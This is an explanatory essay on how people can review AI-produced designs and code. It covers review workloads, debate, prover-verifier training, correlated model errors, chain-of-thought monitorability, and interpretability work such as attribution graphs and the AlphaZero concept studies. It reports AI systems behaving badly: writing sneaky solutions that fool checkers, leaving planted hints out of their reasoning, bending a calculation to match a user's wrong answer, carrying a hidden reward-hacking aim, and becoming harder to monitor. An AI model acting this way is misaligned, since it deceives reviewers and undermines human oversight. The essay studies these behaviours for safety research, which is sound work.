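A proof needs a formal specification, and nobody can formally specify that a program will be easy to maintain or that a control panel won't confuse its operator. Engineers check such requirements by review, in which someone other than the author examines the work and decides whether to accept it. A reviewer doesn't have to know how the author found a design, so she can review one that came from an untraceable search. But she needs time and enough knowledge to judge the design itself.

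### A company that ran short of reviewers

Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, which a colleague can comment on, approve or reject before anyone merges it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number they merged. They reached that target in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

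The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. AI reviewers took over much of the work:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

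The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, as before, but approved about twice as many without comment.

Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures would miss a fault that takes a year to cause trouble, or working code that nobody can later modify. He and his colleagues also warn that the changes labelled as AI-written may have been the safer ones.

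Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show a trace, but this gap disappeared in results weighted by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without explicit review.

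Studies also differ on whether AI-written changes take longer to review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds of review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' changes merged faster than people's on average, perhaps because they were smaller and more focused.

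In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers surveyed used AI to understand a change or guide their review, but the results did not support the idea that this solves the problem of having too much to review. In *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026), Aleti, Hoda and colleagues propose that people examine selected evidence, such as an AI's assumptions and the links between its code and the requirements, instead of trying to read everything. They have not tested this, and a reviewer who sees only what an AI has selected may miss whatever it left out.

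Alignment researchers have worked on a harder version of the problem, where the reviewer couldn't judge the whole work even with unlimited time. They have tried splitting the work into smaller parts, having AI systems argue in front of the reviewer, and training an AI to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow.

### Splitting the work into parts

Someone who can't judge a whole design may still be able to judge each calculation in it. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried this approach on book summaries. Their model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. A person could judge any step by reading only the text that went into it, without reading the book. About 5% of the book summaries were as good as human-written ones.

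Splitting a task can also make errors easier to correct. In 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had language models solve a 20-disc Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that got 99.99% of them right would make about 105 mistakes. The researchers treated each move as a separate task and had several model runs vote on it, and the system finished without an error. But the researchers had given the models a rule for choosing each move, so people had already worked out how to divide the problem.

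The main weakness of this method is that some faults appear only when the parts interact. Suppose one reviewer confirms that a pump runs smoothly at eight turns a second, and another confirms that a floor can carry the pump's weight. If the floor naturally vibrates eight times a second, it will shake badly when the pump runs, although both reviewers were right. Someone has to check the combinations too, and 100 parts have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

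Engineers keep this manageable by restricting how parts can affect one another, as a clock does for logic gates. An unrestricted search may produce a design that breaks such limits. Nobody could have approved Thompson's evolved circuit cell by cell, because it depended on cells that had no wired path to the output. A dishonest author could also get a flaw past part-by-part review by spreading it across several parts that each look harmless.

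### Debate before a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems could argue for opposite answers while a less capable judge decides which one wins. Suppose system A says that a crane can safely lift 20 tonnes, and system B says that its mounting bolts would break. A replies that four bolts share the load, and B points out that the drawing shows only two. The judge can resolve this dispute by looking at the drawing, without analysing the rest of the crane. Irving and his colleagues hope that training both systems to win will reward honesty, because a lie should be harder to defend than the truth.

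In their first experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with language models in 2024. The judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read and quote. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88% and that of language models acting as judges from 48% to 76%.

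In those experiments, the judge lacked information that the debaters could supply. A reviewer of an engineering design often has all the documents but lacks the skill to judge them. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate in both situations. Judges that couldn't see the relevant text did better with debate than when they answered alone. Results were mixed when the judges could see everything but were weaker models than the debaters.

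A simpler arrangement uses one AI as a critic. Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to point out bugs in AI-written code, and people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also reported bugs that weren't there. People working with it reported fewer of these false bugs than the model did alone, and found about as many real ones.

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described the most serious known weakness of debate. System A could give an argument of 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. B may know from a simulation that A's conclusion is false but be unable to say which step is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the wrong one. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate in which, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can beat such an argument without using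 much more computation than its opponent. This is a mathematical result, so it doesn't show whether engineers would judge real designs better.

### Writing for a weaker checker

An AI can also learn to write solutions that are easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with school mathematics problems whose answers they already knew:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.
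2. A larger model, the prover, practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In the sneaky role, it earns one for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. The verifier trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the cycle repeats.

The sneaky role makes it harder for the verifier to rely on superficial signs of quality, such as a confident tone. As training went on, people with little time became better at judging the helpful solutions, although the researchers had trained the prover only against the small model. When the researchers instead rewarded the prover only for correct answers, people made nearly twice as many errors judging its solutions as before that training. The more readable prover was less accurate than the one trained this simpler way.

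People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so learning to fool a small model taught the prover to fool people too. So it is important to reward correctness as well as acceptance, which the researchers could do only because they knew the answers. In another 2024 experiment, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to win people's approval. The models got no better at their tasks, but people accepted their bad answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming.

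Readable reasoning can mislead a reviewer even if nobody has trained the model to persuade her. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to act as hiring managers and predict which candidates an employer would hire. For each candidate, participants made an initial prediction, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then made a final prediction. In the second half of the experiment, they also saw a score for the candidate's personality, which mattered more to the outcome than education or experience. Participants knew that the AI did not have this score.

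When the AI showed no reasoning, people's final choices in this half agreed with its recommendation 77.3% of the time. Agreement rose to 81.3% with a short explanation and 81.7% with a long one. People who saw the long explanation also made less use of the personality score, which only they had. It raised their accuracy by 15.0 percentage points, compared with 18.2 for people who saw no reasoning.

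The effect is small, and the participants were not experts. But an engineer is in a similar position when she knows about a fault in the ground that the AI's calculation leaves out. Every participant wrote down their own judgement before seeing the AI's, a common precaution, but this was not enough to prevent the effect. The problem can arise even when the displayed reasoning is faithful, because an accurate account of the AI's reasoning would still have left out the personality score.

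### Reviewers who had worked on the same question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent, a system that plans and carries out work by itself. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results, so the reviewers knew the questions unusually well.

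The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faults in their computing set-up and produced finished papers. People gave some logistical help, extended the deadline and asked for a clearer rewrite. But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had to find a way to detect when a model's data no longer resemble its training data. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would help, which Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called "a huge leap".

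An AI reviewer had noticed the same flaw, objecting that the failure of six hand-designed measures proved little. The AI reviews raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, but listed the fatal ones among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

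The agents' own AI reviewer did not accept a draft in any of about 15 rounds. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show good judgement, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have got the same result. The human reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at such work, though a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

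Most new engineering work won't have a reviewer who has already spent months on the same question. Where people lack the time or knowledge to check it, they will probably rely partly on other AI systems. How much this helps depends on whether those systems make the same mistakes as the author.

### Errors that reviewers share

Suppose an AI makes a serious error in 10% of its designs, and a reviewer misses 10% of serious errors. If she is just as likely to miss this AI's errors as anyone else's, 1% of the designs pass with an error. If she has the same blind spots as the AI, she misses all of its errors, and 10% of the designs pass with one.

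In practice, the reviewer may share only some of the AI's blind spots. If half of the AI's errors fall in the shared ones and she misses a tenth of the rest, 5.5% of the designs pass with an error. A second reviewer with the same blind spots would reduce this only to 5.05%, even if the two miss the remaining errors independently. If the reviewers shared no blind spots with the AI or each other, the rate would fall to 0.1%.

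In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson found that 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than independent programs would. The program decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Students at two universities wrote the versions from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Six versions never failed in a million tests, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of them. Yet in some cases eight versions failed on the same test. The students had also named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

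Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used five coding systems, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

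Many of the failures came from a geometry mistake. Each program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle containing them has a radius of 5. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which has a radius of 13, so they would wrongly answer that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6. Programs written in different languages and by different companies' models made this mistake.

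Ron and colleagues then grouped the programs in threes and took the majority's answer. This reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because voting can't correct an error that most of the programs in a group make. Comparing several programs therefore helped, but much less than it would have if their failures had been independent.

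Language models share errors on other tasks too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. This was more common between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from wrong answers that would also fool people, or from mistakes in the answer key.

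When one model judges another, it will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that, for this reason, judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

Adding more judges of the same kind helps less than it seems. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. They found that the ten together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula for n equally correlated judges gives the same result:

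n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

With the same correlation, 100 judges would be equivalent to only about 4.6 independent ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and another kind of AI judge, so a different type of system may still make the same errors.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without a separate specification can only check whether the code is internally consistent. If a model misunderstood the request and wrote consistent code for the wrong task, a similar model could easily approve it. A specification that a person has checked would help, though the failures in the radar programs show that different authors can make the same mistake when following one.

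### When a different reviewer is worth more

These results suggest that a reviewer who thinks differently from the author can catch more of the author's errors than a more skilled reviewer who thinks like the author. Suppose again that an AI makes errors in 10% of its designs. Reviewer A misses 5% of ordinary errors, but shares the blind spots behind half of this AI's errors and misses all of those. Reviewer B misses 30% of all errors but shares none of the blind spots. About 5.3% of the designs would pass A with an error, compared with 3% for B. A would still look much better than B in a test on other authors' work.

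A reviewer needs to understand the subject as well as be different. Reviewer C barely understands it and misses 90% of errors of every kind, so 9% of the designs would still contain an error after C's review.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether adding a different model as a reviewer catches more errors. The test used 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6 that contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same Claude model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it is a better reviewer rather than because it differs from Claude. A cheaper model from Google did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song, the only author, could not verify some of the study's records,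 so the result needs repeating.

People may be the available reviewers whose reasoning differs most from an AI's. An amateur Go player can see that a ring of stones is in danger when KataGo, a far stronger player, does not. An AI that reasoned exactly as people do would be easier to follow, but a human reviewer would more often make the same errors. So an engineer checking an AI's work has a reason to want it to reason differently from her, provided she can still judge the result. The amateur can do that for the ring of stones, but not for most of KataGo's other moves.

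An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes that the author and other reviewers miss. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate AI judges are and which mistakes they share. A company could similarly add known faults to a few designs and record which human and AI reviewers find each one. The faults should resemble the author's own mistakes, because reviewers may easily find an artificial error, such as a changed sign, and still miss a false assumption that misled the author.

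## What can explanations and interpretability add?

A reviewer who has accepted a design may still want to know why it works, or why the AI chose it. People have to study the AI to learn why it chose a design, but not to learn why the design works. Engineers can explain how a bridge carries its load from its shape, its materials and the laws of mechanics, without knowing anything about its designer's mind. Physicists explained some of Urania's detector designs in the same way.

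In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) similarly separate explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works. An accurate account of how a model designed a bridge can't replace an analysis of the bridge itself. If an engineer learns that an AI chose a steel beam because that size was common in its training data, the engineer still doesn't know whether the beam is strong enough.

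An explanation of the design is usually enough when known theory covers it and engineers can test the rest. The model's internal workings matter more when nobody can test its work fully, or when it may have aimed at passing the check. Suppose an engineer asks an AI for the safe load of an old bridge and attaches an earlier report that wrongly gives 40 tonnes. The AI also gives 40 tonnes, with a page of calculations. The agreement supports the figure only if the AI worked independently. It could instead have started from 40 and picked a thickness for some hidden, rusty steel that gave that answer, and the page of calculations could look the same.

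### Do models mention what changed their answers?

The easiest evidence to get about a model's reasoning is its own account. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often such accounts mention an influence the researchers had planted. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with one of six kinds of hint. One kind was a comment from the user that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. Another was an answer included in the prompt and described as coming from unauthorised access to a system.

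If a model chose C without a hint but A with a hint that pointed to A, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The researchers adjusted their results for answers that would have changed by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. When the hint involved unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

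In six settings, the researchers also trained a model on questions whose hints pointed to wrong answers, and rewarded it for choosing those answers. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. It often wrote a long argument for the wrong answer instead.

Something similar could happen with the old bridge. A chain of thought can contain a sound argument for A and omit only the reason the model favoured A, so leaving out the hint doesn't mean that most of what the models wrote was false. The tests also made the hint easy to omit, since a model can copy an answer without writing down any reasoning. Both models are now old.

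### Why long calculations are harder to hide

A model may have less choice about what it writes during a long calculation, because a transformer can send a result back to its lower layers only by writing it down (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*).

Suppose a model has 60 layers and a calculation has 200 steps, each of which depends on the one before. If each step takes one layer, the model can do at most 60 steps before it writes a word. It needs four passes through the layers, so it has to write down intermediate results three times for the next pass to use. Models learn language from people, and Korbak and colleagues think that current models normally use words in their ordinary senses, though a model could in principle write these results in a private code.

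On easier tasks, a model may still write out its reasoning from habit. In several experiments, models that were about to exploit a flaw in a test wrote that they would. This makes it worthwhile to have a second AI, called a monitor, read the chain of thought and flag anything suspicious. Researchers call a model's reasoning monitorable to the extent that a monitor can use it to detect what the model is doing. A chain of thought can help a monitor even if it leaves out part of the reasoning.

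Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warn that developers could easily lose this advantage. If developers reward a model only for right answers, its chain of thought may drift away from readable English. If they also reward reasoning for looking good, the model may learn to write such reasoning whether or not it reflects how the model reaches its answers. New designs might also let models reason more without words. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They add that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety on tasks that the model could do without writing out its reasoning.

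*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using a language model to score chains of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). An engineer could ask the same questions about an AI's design notes. But an account can score well on both and still be unfaithful. For example, Claude said it had carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59, which is a clear and complete method, but it had actually used a different one.

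### GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests, in which Astra does a task and a monitor then answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced Astra's answer. The monitor may see only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or everything.

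OpenAI's score depends on both the share of real cases the monitor catches and the share of innocent ones it clears. Multiplying the two gives a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% a score of 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing.

When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, it scored lower for Astra than for Sol across most reasoning lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often omitted the evidence the monitor needed and were sometimes almost empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, but it remained in two of the tests. In those tests, the researchers' change to the task shifted Astra's answers, while its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason. This resembles what Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found in older models.

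A monitor given everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol, but a monitor given only actions and final answers did better. In two tests, this was because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the hint.

Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing down any reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the time horizon for work done this way may have grown about tenfold. As that horizon grows, models need to write down their reasoning for fewer tasks, which weakens the argument from long calculations.

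OpenAI still released Astra because it broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol in the company's tests. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The strongest evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which researchers told it to, and these don't show how often it would try in ordinary work. But OpenAI concludes that people need ways to examine models beyond reading their chain of thought.

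Fortune (2026) reports a further worry about Astra because it is a looped transformer, which can send information through the same layers several times before it writes a word. A 60-layer model that used its layers three times could do 180 steps between words, so the 200-step calculation would need to pass through the text only once. The experts who spoke to Fortune were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

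### Tracing a calculation inside the model

Interpretability methods explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, so they don't depend on what the model writes. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used one of these methods, the attribution graph, to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. This is how they discovered the two paths by which it adds 36 and 59. The method works as follows:

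1. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neurons using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used 30 million features.
2. They look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "Texas".
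3. For one particular prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They add a correction for anything the second network fails to reproduce.
4. They remove the weakest links, group similar features together and draw what remains as a graph.
5. They strengthen or suppress a feature in the original model and see whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

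Suppose the feature for saying "Austin" receives a total input of 4. If the "Texas" feature has an activity of 5 and a link to it of strength 0.5, it contributes 2.5. Another 1 might come directly from "Dallas", and the last 0.5 from the correction, which nobody can interpret.

Lindsey and colleagues found a pattern like this when they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. One path went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another went straight from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The answer changed as expected, which showed that the Texas features in the graph had helped cause the original answer. Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of evidence when they swapped "spider" for "ant" and the number of legs the model gave changed.

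The researchers also examined a case of unfaithful reasoning. They asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and told it that the user had got 4 by hand. The cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and the answer was therefore 4. According to the attribution graph, the model worked backwards from the user's 4 to get 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

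An engineer who read only the text would have seen two ordinary steps. She could have found the mistake with a calculator, but the attribution graph also showed why the model made it. That could help her decide whether to trust the model's other figures, such as the thickness of steel that nobody can measure.

### How much assurance can this give?

Anthropic's researchers say their graphs gave them a satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those, the graphs captured only part of the calculation. The graphs don't explain how the model selects which earlier words to use, and the second network may reach the same result as the original through different steps. Without corrections, the second network predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time.

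The work is also slow. At the time, it took a person a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. At three hours per 30 words, a design discussion of 50,000 words would take about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work, assuming the effort grows only in proportion to the length. AI may speed up the labelling, though people would then have to check the labels.

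Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in April 2025 that interpretability could eventually work like a brain scan for AI, and set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. A month later, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, wrote that interpretability is useful as one safeguard among several, but doubted that it would detect deception in advanced systems with high reliability. His team had found that features like those in attribution graphs were worse at detecting harmful requests than a probe, a simple formula trained to find one chosen signal in a model's internal numbers. Korbak and colleagues wrote in July that interpretability would need further breakthroughs to become a reliable tool for overseeing AI agents.

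An experiment from March 2025 gives the optimists some support. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have the hidden aim of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the aim. The three teams that found it had access to the model's internals and training data, while the team that failed could only send the model messages. The successful teams used several methods, so it is unclear how much interpretability contributed.

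Finding a hidden aim is also easier to interpret than finding nothing. Suppose 10% of models have a dangerous hidden aim, and an investigation finds it in 75% of those models and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing in a model, the chance that the model has such an aim falls from 10% to about 2.7%. If the investigation finds only 25% of hidden aims, the chance falls only to about 7.7%. Nobody knows the real detection rate for new models, because researchers can measure it only on aims that they have planted or already discovered.

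Afroogh and colleagues object more generally to explaining a model with a second, simpler one. If the second model were completely faithful, people would understand the original and it would no longer be a black box. So the second model must be unfaithful, or people don't know how faithful it is. They recommend that experts check an AI's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. They also distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which means depending on a system in practice because it performs consistently and people can check its output.

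Their objection applies partly to attribution graphs, which also depend on a second network. But people can still use an incomplete explanation to make a prediction and test it on the original model, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California. Afroogh and colleagues support technical analysis of a model's internals, and they mainly object to explanations that developers offer to win users' trust.

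Engineers may also get a useful warning without a full explanation. For example, a probe could raise an alarm when a model appears to detect that it is being tested. OpenAI is investigating such methods as an alternative to monitoring the chain of thought.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can also study an unfamiliar solver to learn from it. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2022) found that AlphaZero's internal representations corresponded to many human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev et al., 2025) then looked for concepts that people did not already have.

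AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared its top-rated continuation with lower-rated ones and recorded the numbers that make up its internal state after each move. They then searched for a pattern that scored at least as high on every state in the top-rated continuation as on the matching state in the lower-rated ones, while using as few of those numbers as possible.

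Suppose each state had only three numbers. After each of two moves in the preferred line, the states are (4, 7, 2) and (5, 3, 6), and in a worse line they are (1, 7, 3) and (2, 4, 6). The first number is higher in the preferred line both times, so a pattern that uses only that number would be enough to tell the lines apart. The second and third numbers are each equal once and lower once. In the layer where the researchers did most of their work, each state has 16,384 numbers.

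This produced many concepts, including some that described familiar ideas or fitted only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It learned much faster from them than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts, mostly because no version of AlphaZero fell below the 20% limit.

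The researchers also removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because patterns from AlphaZero's own games didn't describe them better than patterns from human games did. About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original concepts passed both stages. The test measures novelty mathematically, so a concept that passes may still combine ideas that chess players know separately.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each player first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

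| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The grandmasters' share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the group was small. They also say that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the players to look for surprising moves in general. The test on the earlier version of AlphaZero included a comparison group that studied unrelated positions, but the test on the grandmasters did not.

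One of the puzzles shows what a player could learn. The grandmaster chose to move White's bishop to a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first moves it further along the same diagonal, which tempts Black to drive it back with a pawn, and then retreats to the natural square. This takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the defence around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

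*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also describes a failure. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about giving up a pawn to gain space, but then missed a similar idea in a new puzzle. Studying a few examples was evidently not always enough for a player to recognize the idea elsewhere.

### Four tests of an explanation

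An explanation can be interesting or help a player improve without being good enough for an engineer to rely on. To justify reliance, it should pass four tests:

- It identifies causes, so that changing a supposed cause changes the result.
- It covers the cases that matter, including rare ones where failure would be serious.
- It predicts what will happen in new conditions, and people write the prediction down before they check it.
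- It survives serious attempts to refute it, including comparisons with other explanations.

By the test of causes, the explanation of why AlphaZero's bishop move works is strong, because the position of one pawn decides whether the queen sacrifice succeeds. The evidence that AlphaZero chose the move because of the concept behind it is weaker. Schut and colleagues showed that strengthening a concept inside AlphaZero could make it better at solving puzzles on that theme, but they did this with concepts that people had already labelled, not with the newly discovered ones.

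The concept does less well on coverage. The method looks for one simple pattern behind each plan, but a plan may depend on several patterns, or on one too complicated for the method to find. The researchers also chose the puzzles because they fitted the concept. Someone who understands the concept therefore can't tell how many of AlphaZero's other moves it explains.

There is some evidence of prediction. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles but two of the four new ones. However, a player who had learned nothing and had a 25% chance on each new puzzle, the group's average at the start, would still have about a 26% chance of solving at least two. The results for all 13 concepts together are better evidence that the players learned something, but they don't show that anyone learned this concept.

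The earlier version of AlphaZero learned more from positions that illustrate the concept than from random ones, so the concept has passed one test that could have refuted it. Repeating this comparison with grandmasters would show whether they had learned the concept or had only become more willing to consider strange moves. A harder test would be to find positions where, according to the explanation, AlphaZero should provoke the pawn, and count how often it does something else.

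## When is it reasonable to rely on a design nobody understands?

Few explanations of an AI's work would pass all four of those tests, so engineers will often have to decide whether to rely on a design that performs well but that nobody can explain. Philosophers worked on a similar problem before today's language models existed, because scientists already relied on computer simulations with too many steps for anyone to follow.

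### Epistemic opacity

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't then know every part of it that is relevant to what she can learn from it. The process is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes knowing all those parts impossible. Thompson's evolved circuit was opaque in 1996 and became less so once he and Layzell had analysed it. A weather simulation that runs through quadrillions of steps is essentially opaque to every human. Humphreys thinks this leaves people in an "anthropocentric predicament", where they must evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

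Whether a process is opaque depends on which of its parts matter. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) take these to be the steps of the justification, so a process is opaque to someone who can't reach and check all of those steps. On this reading, someone who uses an obscure search can still have a clear justification for its result. For example, checking the coefficients of the 48-multiplication method for matrices justifies the method, however obscure the search that found it.

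### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Formanek argue that people can be justified in believing a result they can't trace if a reliable process produced it. They adapt this idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory of knowledge, reliabilism. Goldman compared such a process to an espresso machine. A reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, but a bad machine that makes one by luck may not. In Goldman's theory, the drinker doesn't have to know that the machine is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that a researcher must have reasons to trust the methods she used to judge the process reliable. They admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

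They name four sources of reliability for a simulation:

- verification and validation, which they consider stronger than expert judgement
- robustness analysis, in which researchers see whether differently built models give the same result
- the record of a technique's past successes and failures
- expert judgement, which is rather weak by itself.

As an example of robustness, Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one that followed individual people and one that followed whole populations. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though the population simulation predicted 5 to 10% more people affected. This agreement is useful, but it could not reveal a mistake in the initial conditions, which both simulations shared. Durán and Formanek also offer no way to measure how much each source of reliability adds.

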